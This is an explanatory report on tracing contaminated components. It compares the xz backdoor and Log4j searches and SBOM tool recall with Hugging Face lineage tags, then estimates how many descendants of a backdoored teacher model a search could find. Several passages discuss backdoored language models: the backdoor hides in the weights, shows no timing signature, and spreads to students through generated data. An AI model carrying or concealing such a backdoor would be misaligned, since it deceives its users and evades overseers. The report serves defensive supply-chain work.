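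### Everything built while the library was installed

In Ubuntu, the backdoored xz had reached only "proposed", a staging area for the upcoming 24.04 release, so most people testing that version never received it. But Ubuntu's build machines had it installed while they compiled thousands of other packages. Analysts did not yet know everything the malicious code could do, and it might have tampered with those packages.

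In the forum thread *What's happening in Noble repositories?*, an Ubuntu contributor explained that the team was treating every package for the relevant type of processor as "tainted" if it had been built while the library was installed. A provisional count found 7,207 such packages. The contributor stressed that these were not simply the packages that depended on xz. For most of those, replacing the library was enough.

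Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) that it would remove and rebuild everything built since 26 February. It set up new build machines and postponed the test release by a week. As a similar precaution, Red Hat required a fresh installation on all its own machines that ran the affected Fedora versions.

Ubuntu identified these 7,207 packages by their build dates. An SBOM that lists the contents of a finished package would not have identified them, because xz was present on the machine that built them and not necessarily in the package. If the build dates were right, the search found every exposed package, though possibly none of them was affected. Red Hat found no evidence of further tampering on the systems it examined. Ubuntu accepted the extra work because rebuilding a package takes less effort than proving that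 it is clean.

### Why Log4j was harder to find

The vulnerable versions of Log4j had accumulated over eight years, while the bad versions of xz circulated for less than five weeks. Log4j was often nested several layers deep in commercial products, but most copies of the backdoored xz were ordinary operating-system packages, which the package manager lists by name and version. Users of xz could also return to an older version at once, whereas Log4j's users had to keep up with a series of new fixes.

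xz was hardly an obscure component, however. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it. The search stayed small because the bad versions had little time to spread. Hamer and colleagues credit distributions such as Debian, which adopt new software in stages, with reducing the number of affected systems. Even so, some copies escaped, and researchers were still finding backdoored container images on a public site in 2025.

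This search provides almost no evidence about SBOMs, and there seems to be no documented case of an organization using one to find its copies of xz. The closest accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. Snyk explains how its scanner can find xz among direct and transitive dependencies. Oligo claims that many rival tools missed the backdoor at first because they relied on the US national vulnerability database, which had not yet analyzed it. Fortress Information Security argues that a similar backdoor released at large scale would require SBOM analysis, and concedes that the industry is behind on this. These accounts deserve little weight because none of them reports how long a customer's search took or what it missed.

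The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* has less of a commercial interest, but its claim that SBOMs would speed up the response is a policy argument, not a finding. There also appears to be no official review comparable to the Cyber Safety Review Board's study of Log4j. The closest is a CISA blog post, summarized by Cybersecurity Dive. The post urges companies that use open-source software to support its maintainers with money or developers' time. That support might make another Jia Tan less likely to succeed, but the post does not help anyone judge how well organizations searched.

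### What would replace the two version numbers

No comparable search for the descendants of a teacher model is publicly known, so the comparison with AI is an inference. The distinction between discovering a backdoor and locating it also applies to AI models. Even if a lineage record correctly showed that a student learned from teacher T, and T's developer had signed the model file, neither the record nor the signature would show that T had a backdoor.

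The kind of delay that led Freund to the xz backdoor probably would not expose a backdoor in an AI model. The xz backdoor was extra code that took time to run, but a model's backdoor is part of the same weights that produce all its other answers. A typical language model does about the same amount of calculation for each word whether or not the trigger is present. Someone would have to come across the harmful behavior or find it with tests designed to detect it.

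If someone did discover the contamination, investigators would need something to search for. A model's closest equivalent of a version number is a checkpoint, a copy of its weights saved at one point in training. When a developer publishes a checkpoint, anyone can record its digest and later check whether it was the contaminated one.

Many teacher models run only on their developer's servers, so customers have no file from which to compute a digest. Customers send prompts to a model name, and the developer may replace the checkpoint behind that name. Customers can record the name and date of each answer, and the developer can record which checkpoint was in use on which dates. Together, these records give a period of use, similar to the one Ubuntu used to select its packages.

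Suppose a teacher model used a bad checkpoint from 1 March to 30 June, and someone collected 100,000 of its answers at a steady rate from 1 February to 31 March. If each answer has a date, the dataset's owner can identify and discard the 53,000 or so from March. If the record gives only the teacher's name, all 100,000 are suspect, and the dataset's publication date would not help to separate them.

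A student model's exposure depends on when the teacher model generated the answers, not when someone trained the student on them. Once Ubuntu removed the bad library from its build machines, new packages were safe, but saved answers remain contaminated. A student trained in December on answers from April would still be exposed.

The start of the period could be as uncertain as it was with xz. If an attacker had worked at the teacher model's developer for two years, investigators would have to decide whether to trust any checkpoint from those years.

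### If discovery had taken a year

According to O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source*, the xz backdoor was discovered only weeks before several distributions would have included it in their general releases. If discovery had taken another year, the search would have had to cover production servers and products built on those distributions. Ubuntu's search by date would have selected a much larger share of its packages, and the attacker would have had months to use the backdoor.

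A year would probably matter even more for a teacher, because its descendants can have descendants of their own. As an invented example, suppose that the teacher and each of its descendants give rise to one new dataset or model every two months. The total, including the teacher, then doubles every two months:

number of descendants after *k* two-month periods = 2^*k* − 1

In this example, the teacher has one descendant after two months and 63 after a year. Only six of the 63 come directly from the teacher. The rest come from other descendants, and the most distant is six steps from the teacher. Real growth would be less regular, and most models probably have no descendants. Still, the example shows why a list of the teacher's direct users might be nearly complete after a few weeks but could miss most of the exposed items after a year.

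Fixing the problem would also become harder. Returning the teacher to an earlier checkpoint would not fix students that had already learned from the bad one. Their developers would have to retrain them without the contaminated data or withdraw them. Ubuntu could rebuild 7,207 packages within weeks because one organization had the source code, the build machines and the dates. After a year, a teacher's descendants would belong to many organizations, some of which might no longer have the data they trained on.

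## How much software and model records leave out

Few organizations had a usable SBOM during the Log4Shell emergency, so it could not be used to judge how complete SBOMs are. Researchers have since measured this by comparing the SBOMs that tools produce with independent lists of what the software uses. Studies of AI models have instead counted how many records have a particular field filled in, which is weaker evidence of completeness because a filled field can still be wrong or incomplete.

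### How a tool compiles an SBOM

A large program can have hundreds of components, too many to list by hand, so developers generate SBOMs with tools. These tools typically read the files used by package managers, the programs that download and install libraries, rather than analyzing the program's code. A manifest lists the libraries the developers asked for. A lock file lists the exact versions the package manager chose, including transitive dependencies. A package database lists what the package manager installed on a finished system.

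Suppose the payroll program's manifest lists report-writer, "version 3.0 or later". A tool that reads only the manifest can find the library's name, but not which version the program uses or that the library needs Log4j. If the developers kept a lock file, the tool can find both there, listed as report-writer 3.2.0 and log4j-core 2.14.1. Otherwise, the tool can look up report-writer in an online registry, or run the package manager and see what it installs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, warn that such lookups can produce exact version numbers that the developers never specified, so the SBOM might list a different version from the one the payroll program is running.

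The result also depends on when someone runs the tool. Before a program is built, the tool cannot determine what the finished version will include, and after the build, some information about the dependencies may be gone. In *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java*, Balliu, Baudry and colleagues (2023) give the example of jbom, which examines the finished archive. It could list dependencies but not determine which ones required which others.

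Balliu and colleagues ran jbom and five other tools on 26 open-source Java projects and compared the results with the dependency lists from Maven, the build system that all the projects used. Tika, the project with the most dependencies, had 186 direct and 563 indirect ones. Given the same project, the six tools captured different sets of dependencies. Two of the tools produced different files when the researchers ran them twice. One of these, jbom, also gave different digests for the same components, which would prevent anyone from finding a bad component by its digest.

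### Where entries get lost

The simplest gap arises when a tool does not recognize a file. Python projects usually list their dependencies in a file called requirements.txt, but Wang and colleagues found projects that used install.txt instead. A tool that looks only for the usual name finds no dependencies in those projects. Some tools also search a program's code for the names of the libraries it loads, but those names can differ from the ones in the package registry. For example, Python programs load the image-processing package opencv-python under the name cv2.

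Tools also miss software that no package manager installed. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. About half contained at least one package installed by hand, for example by downloading it with a script. Leading SBOM tools missed 30 to 70 percent of these installations.

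An SBOM can list a component without showing everything that depends on it. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in bt, a Java library for BitTorrent downloads. One of its parts, bt-dht, uses Google's Guava library without declaring it. This works only because another part, bt-core, brings Guava in. An SBOM that includes transitive dependencies would list Guava but not show that bt-dht uses it directly. The version of Guava concerned had a known flaw, so someone who established that bt-core never ran the flawed code might wrongly conclude that the whole program was safe.

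A missing version number can cause an SBOM to leave out other components. GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, generates SBOMs for the projects it hosts. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined these SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, a thousand in each of ten programming languages. It found that when a direct dependency had no version, GitHub's tool left out everything below it. If report-writer had no version, for example, the payroll program's SBOM would list report-writer but not Log4j.

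This omission makes the remaining entries look better than they are. Every transitive dependency in the 10,000 SBOMs had a version number because the tool had dropped any it could not trace. Missing version numbers are most common in Python and Java. Only 30 percent of the Python SBOMs and 41 percent of the Java ones gave a version for every direct dependency, compared with 99 percent for Swift, Apple's programming language.

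### How many dependencies the tools find

Wang and colleagues tested six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in C or C++, Java and Python. To measure accuracy, they randomly selected 100 small Python projects and used the projects' own files and code to list the 660 packages the tools should have found. Two of the researchers checked each entry independently.

The best tool, GitHub's gh-sbom, found 58.5 percent of the packages, counting only the 36 projects for which it produced a valid SBOM. The next best, cdxgen, found 43 percent, and each of the others found less than 25 percent. Scancode found none. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half contained only information about scancode.

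These results apply to small Python projects and to the tool versions available in October 2024. Some information was also missing from the projects themselves, which stated no version for about three quarters of the 660 packages. For those packages, even a tool that read every file correctly could not have determined whether the project used a vulnerable release.

Bhuiyan and colleagues found a wider range of results. They compared GitHub's tool with three others on 200 projects in each of three languages. For Python, they installed each project's dependencies in a clean environment and listed everything that was installed. For Java, they used Maven's list, and for JavaScript, the project's lock file. The table shows each tool's recall, averaged over the projects.

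| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Microsoft's tool found nearly all the components in Java projects, the language Log4j is written in, while GitHub's found well under half. GitHub's tool generally reported more Python components than Microsoft's, but fewer of them matched what was installed. The JavaScript results may make the tools look better than they are, because the researchers only included projects that had a lock file for the tools to read.

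The two studies give similar figures for GitHub's tools on Python, but for Microsoft's the first gives 24 percent and the second 66 percent. The studies used different projects and reference lists, and possibly different tool versions. Wang and colleagues listed packages that were evident from a project's files and code, while Bhuiyan and colleagues listed everything the package manager installed. The second kind of list would favor a tool that follows transitive dependencies well. An organization therefore cannot assume that one published percentage is the recall of its own SBOMs.

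Wang and colleagues also compared the tools with each other. For each project, they divided the number of packages that both tools in a pair listed by the length of the longer list. This overlap averaged 8 percent for C and C++, 10 percent for Python and 13 percent for Java. When they repeated the experiment a year later with new versions of the tools, the overlap was no higher. On average, the new and year-old versions of the same tool had only about half of their packages in common.

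The tools disagree partly because they identify the same package differently. The researchers normally required two entries to share a name and to match well enough on version and package address, a standard identifier that includes the package's source. When they accepted a match on the name alone, agreement between two of the tools on C and C++ projects rose from 3 to 76 percent, although agreement between most other pairs barely changed. Bhuiyan and colleagues ignored versions when they compared GitHub's tool with Microsoft's, and found that the two agreed on about three quarters of the components in Go, JavaScript and Rust projects.

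Two SBOMs that both list Log4j but disagree on its version could lead organizations searching for a bad component to opposite decisions. If an organization changes or updates its SBOM tool, a component could also appear in or disappear from its inventory even though the software hasn't changed.

### Libraries copied into other archives

Even Microsoft's 98.4 percent for Java is a share of the dependencies that Maven lists, and that list leaves out libraries copied into another library's archive.

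Java developers make such copies when they put several libraries into one archive, which gives users a single file to install. Some developers also rename the copied code so that a program can contain two versions of the same library without a conflict. *Uncovering Hidden Inclusions of Vulnerable Dependencies in Real-World Java Projects* (Schott, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) explains why renamed copies are hard to find. A Java library consists of units of code called classes, and the full name of each class includes the name of its package. Renaming the package changes every reference to those classes in the compiled code. The copy then has a different name and a different digest, although it behaves the same way.

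An SBOM tool that reads the manifest lists the outer archive but misses the library inside it. This has happened with Log4j. Rasheed and colleagues cite earlier work that found several copies of log4j-core 2.14.1 still vulnerable to Log4Shell.

Schott and colleagues built a tool, Unshade, that restores some of the missing entries. It starts with a database of library versions known to be vulnerable and computes two digests for every class in them. The first digest uses the compiled code as it is, and the second uses the code with all package names removed. Write Q(L) for the set of first digests of a vulnerable library L, and U(L) for the set of second digests. Unshade computes the same two sets for each archive A listed in a project's SBOM, and looks for either of these matches:

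Q(L) ⊆ Q(A): A contains an unaltered copy of L

U(L) ⊆ U(A): A contains a copy of L that may have new package names

The symbol ⊆ means that every digest in the first set is also in the second. When Unshade finds a match, it adds L to the SBOM so an ordinary scanner can look up L's known flaws.

The researchers applied Unshade to 1,808 of the most popular Java projects on GitHub. It found at least one hidden copy of a vulnerable library in 899 of them (49.7 percent), and these projects had more than eight such copies on average. The additions to the SBOMs produced 7,712 CVE entries that a standard scanner had not reported. Many of these must be repeats, because the database of flaws had only 5,557 entries for Java libraries.

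The true number of hidden copies is probably higher. Unshade requires every class of the vulnerable library to be present, so it would miss a copy if a developer had removed or edited even one class. It also searches only the archives listed in the SBOM. However, some hidden copies may not be exploitable.

Reddypalle and colleagues found a similar problem in plugins for Jenkins, a server that automatically builds and tests software. In 57 plugins, the archive contained a different version of a library than the manifest declared, so an SBOM could list a safe version when the actual copy was vulnerable.

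A misleading entry can do more harm than a missing one. If a manifest declares log4j-core 2.17.1 but the archive contains 2.14.1, an SBOM based on the manifest would list the patched version, and the owner would reasonably conclude there was nothing to fix.

According to Rasheed and colleagues, the two main software inventory (SBOM) formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record this kind of copying by marking a component as a variant of another. Such a marking is close to a lineage record for software, and it has the same weakness, since it works only if the person who made the copy adds it.

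### What Hugging Face models declare

On Hugging Face, a publisher can record a model's lineage in tags on the model card. In the earlier example, the publisher of F could name student S in the base-model tag, and the laboratory that trained S could name dataset D in the datasets tag. These tags are much like a software manifest, because other tools read them to work out where a model came from.

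*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected the tags of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. The tags named a base model for 568,496 models (29.6 percent) and at least one training dataset for only 136,890 (7.1 percent).

Jewitt and colleagues gathered 12,514 different dataset names from the more popular models and their ancestors, but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. Publishers often left out part of the name, such as the organization that owned the dataset. An incomplete name may still help a person identify the dataset, but an automated search cannot use it.

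The figures for all models include many that hardly anyone uses. Only 7.7 percent had received at least one "like" from another user. Jewitt and colleagues took these better-known models and added the base models they came from, for a total of 152,246. They could identify a training dataset for about 26 percent of this group, either from the model's own tag or from an ancestor's.

Erfan and colleagues studied more widely used models, selecting the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads from a 2026 snapshot of 2.9 million. They generated an AIBOM for each using an OWASP GenAI Security Project tool that works from the model's card and other public files. Datasets appeared in 38,542 of the AIBOMs, or 39 percent. The share was 65 percent for models that cited a research paper and 35 percent for the rest.

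The difference between 7 and 39 percent suggests that publishers document popular models more carefully, but the comparison is imperfect because the two studies took place at different times and extracted the information in different ways. The OWASP tool may also have missed datasets that a publisher had described. It left several fields, including intended use, empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs, which looks more like a limitation of the tool than an omission by every publisher. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may have influenced which fields appeared. Their list of fields does not include the base model, so their study cannot be used to check the 29.6 percent figure.

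Even when a model card names a dataset, the dataset's origin may be unknown. If S's model card names D, a search can get from S to D, but finding the teacher T requires a further record of which model generated D's text. Neither Jewitt and colleagues nor Erfan and colleagues measured how often synthetic datasets name the model that generated them. Their figures cannot be used to estimate this, because a model's datasets tag does not show whether the data is synthetic or which model produced it.

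A search for a contaminated teacher depends most on this unmeasured link. If neither D's record nor S's record names T, a search that starts from T finds nothing, even if the other tags are complete. The losses compound when a search has to follow several links in a row.

### Valid records that cannot support a search

All 97,940 AIBOMs in the study by Erfan and colleagues had every required field filled in. There are four of these fields: the name of the file format, the version of that format, the AIBOM's serial number and the AIBOM's own version number. All four describe the document rather than the model. An AIBOM for S could therefore look like this and still pass:

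```
bomFormat:     CycloneDX
specVersion:   1.6
serialNumber:  urn:uuid:3f1c...
version:       1
name:          S
description:   No description available
datasets:      (none listed)
```

Software can read this file without errors, but nobody could use it to discover that S descends from T. Its description field is filled in but contains no information. This was typical in the study. Nearly all the AIBOMs had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that was more than placeholder text.

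The OWASP tool also scores each AIBOM for completeness on a 100-point scale. It gives 20 points for the required fields, up to 70 for other information about the model and the AIBOM, and up to 10 for links to outside sources, then deducts points for important omissions. The average score was 54. The category averages that Erfan and colleagues report add up to about 57 points before penalties, 20 of which came from the four fields that describe the document. An AIBOM can therefore get a middling score without recording any of the model's ancestry.

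SBOMs have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that all six tools always filled in the formats' mandatory fields, which in CycloneDX are only the format's name and version. They call this an "illusion of completeness" because the same SBOMs often lacked other details that government policy requires, such as each component's supplier.

Stricter rules about which fields an SBOM must include would help only in part. The official US minimum from 2021 requires the name of each component's supplier. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 10,000 GitHub SBOMs, and none met the minimum because none named any suppliers. Checking for required fields caught that omission, but it only covers the components on the list, so it cannot detect that Log4j is missing.

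An empty field in a model's record can also have several meanings. If S has no base-model tag, the laboratory may have trained it from scratch, may not know where its starting weights came from, or may have left the tag blank. CISA's 2026 rule that an SBOM should state which information is unknown would remove some of this ambiguity if publishers applied it to models. Investigators could then distinguish "no base model" from "base model unknown" and would know which models still needed attention.

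### Comparing software with models

The 58.5 percent for software and the 7.1 percent for models aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that model records are eight times worse. The software studies looked at popular projects, while the figure for models covers everything on Hugging Face, including abandoned experiments. The 39 percent for models with more than 100 downloads is a better match, but the software studies measured recall, whereas both model figures are shares of all the models counted, including any with nothing to declare.

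This matters most for base models, because some models have no parent. If every base-model tag is correct, then:

share of derived models that name a parent = 29.6% ÷ share of all models that have a parent

Nobody needs to know the second share exactly to see how much depends on it.

| Models that have a parent | Of these, models that name one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 99% |

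So the same count could come from records that miss most parents or from records that miss almost none. To find out which, researchers would need a sample of models whose true parents they knew, as Wang and colleagues had for their 100 Python projects. Even a record that names a parent may be incomplete. A merged model such as M has two parents, and a tag that named only G would leave out its descent from T.

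A missing dataset is more likely to be a real omission, since almost every model was trained on some data. The exceptions are models made without further training, such as M, which was produced by averaging weights and so has only the training data of its ancestors. But the 7.1 percent also counts any model that names one dataset, even if its developer used twenty. The share of models with a complete list of their training data must therefore be smaller, unless every publisher that named a dataset named all of them.

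One direct comparison between the two fields concerns licenses. Jewitt and colleagues examined software, models and datasets labeled with one of three common licenses that let anyone reuse the work but require a copy of the license text and a copyright notice. Of the software projects, 74 percent had both, compared with only 3 percent of the models and 2 percent of the datasets. The researchers suggest that the sites encourage different habits, since developers on GitHub customarily add a license file, while Hugging Face lets them choose a license as a tag. Model publishers may therefore be less in the habit of keeping proper records in general, though a missing license text does not prove that the lineage is missing as well.

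In the same study, Jewitt and colleagues found 58 cases in which a model used a dataset that had both the license text and a copyright notice. The model's publisher had kept the dataset's notice in only 16 of them. If publishers treat lineage information similarly, the makers of S, F and M might not pass it on even if the maker of D documented it carefully.

There are more ways to rebuild a missing record for software than for a trained model. Maven can work out a project's dependencies from its manifest, and Unshade can recognize a copied library from its compiled code. Both rely on evidence that is still in the files. Training S on D changes S's weights but does not store D's name or a list of its examples in them. Comparing weights can sometimes identify a model's base model but may miss its teacher. If the laboratory did not record that it trained S on D, the most direct evidence is in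 its training files, provided it has kept them and is willing to share them.

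## Tracing indirect links from a source to its descendants

Finding everything derived from a bad component or teacher model usually requires following a chain of records. Any record in the chain may be missing, so a search can lose most of the descendants even when most of the records exist. How many it loses depends on how many steps separate them from the source, and on whether anyone can follow the records forward from the source at all.

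### How deep Log4j was in Maven Central

Google's Open Source Insights service maps the dependencies of open-source packages. Its team surveyed every version of every package in Maven Central, the largest public repository of Java libraries. As of 16 December 2021, a week after Log4Shell became public, 35,863 packages had at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. That was more than 8 percent of the repository. The average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2 percent of its packages, and the median advisory affects less than 0.1 percent.

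Only about 7,000 of these packages depended on Log4j directly. In more than 80 percent of the total, the affected code was more than one level down. It was five levels down in most packages and nine in some. The payroll program, with Log4j two levels down, would have been one of the easier cases.

Depth also slows repairs. Java developers commonly specify one exact version of each library, so a patched Log4j does not reach a package until its maintainer specifies the new version and publishes again. When Log4j is five levels down, several maintainers may have to do this one after another, starting with the one closest to Log4j. By 16 December, the maintainers of 4,620 packages, about 13 percent, had published a version that used Log4j 2.16.0 or did not use Log4j.

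Log4j was unusually popular, but other flaws in Java libraries also reach most of their users indirectly. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) analyzed 3 million Maven packages. About a third appeared vulnerable only when the researchers counted every transitive dependency, but fewer than 1 percent of all packages could actually reach the vulnerable code.

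*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) counted the dependents of packages that had a known flaw of their own. These packages averaged 17,993 dependents one step away and 142,948 two steps away. If the two groups do not overlap, someone who stopped after one step would have found 11 percent of the combined total. A few very popular libraries probably account for much of these averages, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical library.

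### Naming the exact component

Google soon had to cut its total by about half because its survey had covered two of Log4j's parts, only one of which contained the flaw. Programs request log entries through an interface called log4j-api, and log4j-core processes the requests and performs the lookups that attackers exploited. The CVE record originally listed both parts, so Google counted the packages that depended on either one. The current record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, attributes the flaw only to log4j-core. When Google recounted using log4j-core alone, it found just over 17,000 affected packages as of 19 December, or roughly 4 percent of Maven Central.

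The packages that dropped out used the interface without the core. For example, the Apache Software Foundation lists Apache POI, a library for working with Microsoft Office files, as not affected because it uses only the interface, log4j-api. There were many such packages, probably because the interface is useful on its own. Brian Fox of Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, told Cybersecurity Dive that every other Java logging framework works with the Log4j interface.

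Log4j-core depends on log4j-api, so the wider search should have found every package that the narrower one found. However, its precision was only about 47 percent, assuming nothing changed in the three days between the counts. The depth figures also come from the wider search, so the typical depth for log4j-core alone may differ.

An alert about a contaminated teacher could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer sells a large and a small model under one family name, and only the large one has the backdoor. If the alert names the family, the small model's students will be flagged too, and their developers may spend weeks testing or retraining unaffected models. A name that is too narrow is more dangerous, because a search would miss the students of any contaminated release the alert left out.

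### Following the records in reverse

Google could count the packages that depend on Log4j because each Maven package comes with a file listing its direct dependencies, and all of these files are in one place. Finding an item's descendants requires gathering the ancestor records of many other items and following the links in reverse.

In the earlier example, where dataset D came from teacher T, the records might look like this:

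| Record kept with | Sources it names |
|---|---|
| dataset D | T |
| student S | D |
| fine-tuned copy F | S |
| merged model M | F, G |

To search from T, someone has to build the opposite table, called a reverse index:

| Source | Items that name it |
|---|---|
| T | D |
| D | S |
| S | F |
| F | M |
| G | M |

The search looks up T to find D, then looks up D to find S, and continues until it finds nothing new. T's own record doesn't list these descendants, because T's developer wrote it before they existed. The index needs constant updating because anyone can publish another model trained on D at any time.

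A reverse index covers only the records that the people who built it could read. Google noted that its figures excluded Java software distributed outside Maven Central.

### The search for xz in Docker images

Researchers needed a reverse index for container images, listing which images were built on a given one, but no public index was available at the time. Developers usually start from a base image, such as a version of Debian, and add their own files in layers. Docker Hub is the main public site for sharing these images. Anyone who built on a Debian image from the few weeks when xz was compromised may have copied the backdoor into their own image.

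*Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, is the fullest account of a search for these copies. Binarly had already collected nearly 15 terabytes of Docker images to improve its tool for finding leaked secrets, and it scanned them for the technique that the xz backdoor uses to take over other functions. In August 2025, more than 16 months after Freund's warning, Binarly reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor.

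Binarly next looked for images that other people had built on those 12. Docker's programming interface offers no way to look up which images use a given base, so Binarly wrote a script that checked every image in a repository for a compromised base. Docker Hub had nearly 12 million repositories, some possibly containing thousands of images, so checking them all was not feasible. The researchers instead compiled a list of repositories by hand, including ones they thought likely to use Debian and ones they found by searching Google for the digests of the bad base images.

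The script found 24 more entries in ten repositories, two of which were the same image under different names. They included images for the statistics language R and for neuroscience software. With the 12 base images, the total was more than 35.

Binarly stopped at this second generation. It acknowledged that people could have built further images on those it found, and that only repeating the search from each newly found image would show how far the backdoor had spread. It also looked only at Debian, whose old images remain on Docker Hub, so the number of backdoored images based on Fedora or openSUSE is unknown.

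The recall of this search is also unknown. Binarly described its list of repositories as far from perfect and did not report how many it contained. Even that number would not let anyone extrapolate the result to the rest of Docker Hub, because Binarly deliberately chose repositories that were likely to match. Docker Hub could therefore hold a few dozen backdoored images or many more than the 35 found.

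Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but the images stayed online. The practical danger is limited, as Binarly conceded, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running an SSH server.

Docker images are easier to trace than models in one respect, because a new image normally keeps the layers of its base. Anyone who examines the image can recognize the base by its digest, even after several generations. The hard part is knowing which images to examine. Investigators looking for a teacher model's students would also have to work out which models to examine, and they would have no inherited layers to recognize.

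### How losses multiply over several steps

Suppose that each item's record names its source with probability *p*, and that a gap in one record makes a gap in another neither more nor less likely. To find a descendant *d* steps from the source, a search needs all *d* links between them. The probability that every link is on record is *p* multiplied by itself *d* times:

probability of finding a descendant at depth *d* = *p*^*d*

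Even good records lose a lot at the depths that Google found for Log4j.

| Depth | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 9 | 39% | 1% |

To find 90 percent of the items five steps away, a search would need 98 percent of the links to be on record.

The recall of a whole search depends on how many descendants there are at each depth. As an invented example, suppose a teacher has three children, each child has three of its own, and so on for three generations. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants. Multiplying the size of each generation by the probability of finding one of its members gives the expected number of finds:

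| Generation | Descendants | Found if *p* = 0.9 | Found if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 27 | 19.68 | 5.83 |
| Total | 39 | 29.67 (76%) | 10.87 (28%) |

With *p* = 0.6, the search finds more items in each generation than in the one before, but the share it misses rises from 40 percent in the first generation to 78 percent in the third. Investigators who see only the items it finds might think the search is going well.

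Some gaps also cause the search to miss far more items than others. If one of the 27 youngest items has no record of its source, the search misses only that item, but if one of the teacher's three children has no such record, the search misses that child and its 12 descendants, a third of the total. Even with *p* = 0.9, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of those three links is unrecorded.

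Investigators with limited time should therefore start near the source. If *p* is 0.6 and the teacher's developer can identify all three children from its customer records, expected recall rises from 28 to 46 percent. If investigators instead confirmed the immediate parent of each of the 27 youngest items, they would confirm nine times as many links, but expected recall would rise only to 38 percent.

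Real model families are less regular than this, which can make single links matter even more. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the declared relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own, so the 128 later descendants all came through those two. If one of those two links to Granite 3.1 had not been declared, a search from Granite 3.1 could have missed most of its descendants.

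Many other families on Hugging Face are wide and shallow, with most models made directly from one popular base, so searches in those families would lose less than the example suggests. But Laufer and colleagues also found some families that were nearly 40 generations deep.

### From a teacher to a fine-tuned copy

A search from teacher T has to follow three links to reach the fine-tuned copy F: from T to dataset D, from D to student S, and from S to F. The measured rates for Hugging Face records can be used to estimate how often such a search would succeed.

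No one has measured how often a synthetic dataset names the model that generated it, so assume for now that D names T. For the other two links, the share of all models that name a training dataset is 7.1 percent, and the share that name a base model is 29.6 percent. The probability of reaching F is then:

1 × 0.071 × 0.296 = 0.021, or about 2%

Out of 1,000 such fine-tuned copies, a search would find 21. More widely used models have better records, and 39.4 percent of those with more than 100 downloads name a dataset. Using that rate for S gives:

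1 × 0.394 × 0.296 = 0.117, or about 12%

These estimates are rough, and the assumption about D makes them too high. If only half of synthetic datasets named their teachers, both results would be halved. A dataset tag can also be useless for tracing. The tag that Laufer and colleagues found most often in the metadata was "imagefolder", a generic name for a folder of pictures.

The base-model rate pushes the estimates in the other direction, because the 29.6 percent is a share of all models, including those with no parent, and F has one. Among derived models alone, the share with a named parent could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. It would be about 49 percent in the earlier example, where 60 percent of all models have a parent. The table shows how the result changes.

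| Share of derived models that name their parent | Reaching F, if 7.1% of students name their dataset | Reaching F, if 39.4% do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 12% |
| 49% | 3% | 19% |
| 100% | 7% | 39% |

The search would miss most of the fine-tuned copies even with perfect base-model tags, because it has to find S before it can reach F. Better dataset records would therefore help more than better base-model records.

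The calculation also assumes that F's card names S and not an earlier model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 model cards and found that even informative ones often named only the model at the root of the family. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the direct parent. Suppose the laboratory made S by fine-tuning a public base model B on D. If F's card names only B, it is accurate but incomplete. F then looks like a sibling of S with no connection to T, and a search from T would miss it.

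### Several routes and clustered gaps

Some items descend from the same source by more than one route, and a search needs only one of them to be complete. If two routes share no links and have probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being fully recorded, then:

probability of finding the item = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and each route has three links. One route would lead to the item 22 percent of the time, and two separate routes would raise the chance to 39 percent. If both routes begin with the same dataset and share the link from it to the teacher, the chance would be 35 percent. A second route helps less when it shares more links with the first.

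This is another reason to name the teacher in the student's record as well as the dataset's. The benefit is smaller if the same laboratory made both D and S, since a laboratory that forgets to document one may well forget the other.

More generally, the result changes when gaps in documentation occur together. Such gaps tend to cluster because careful publishers document far more about their models than careless ones do. Erfan and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset also linked to a source-code repository, compared with 55 percent of models with neither.

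If whole families are either careful or careless, average recall is higher than the formula predicts. Suppose *p* is 0.9 in half the families and 0.3 in the other half, so the average is still 0.6. At depth three, a search finds 73 percent of the items in the careful families and 3 percent in the careless ones, or 38 percent overall if both groups have the same number of items at that depth. With *p* = 0.6 everywhere, it would find 22 percent.

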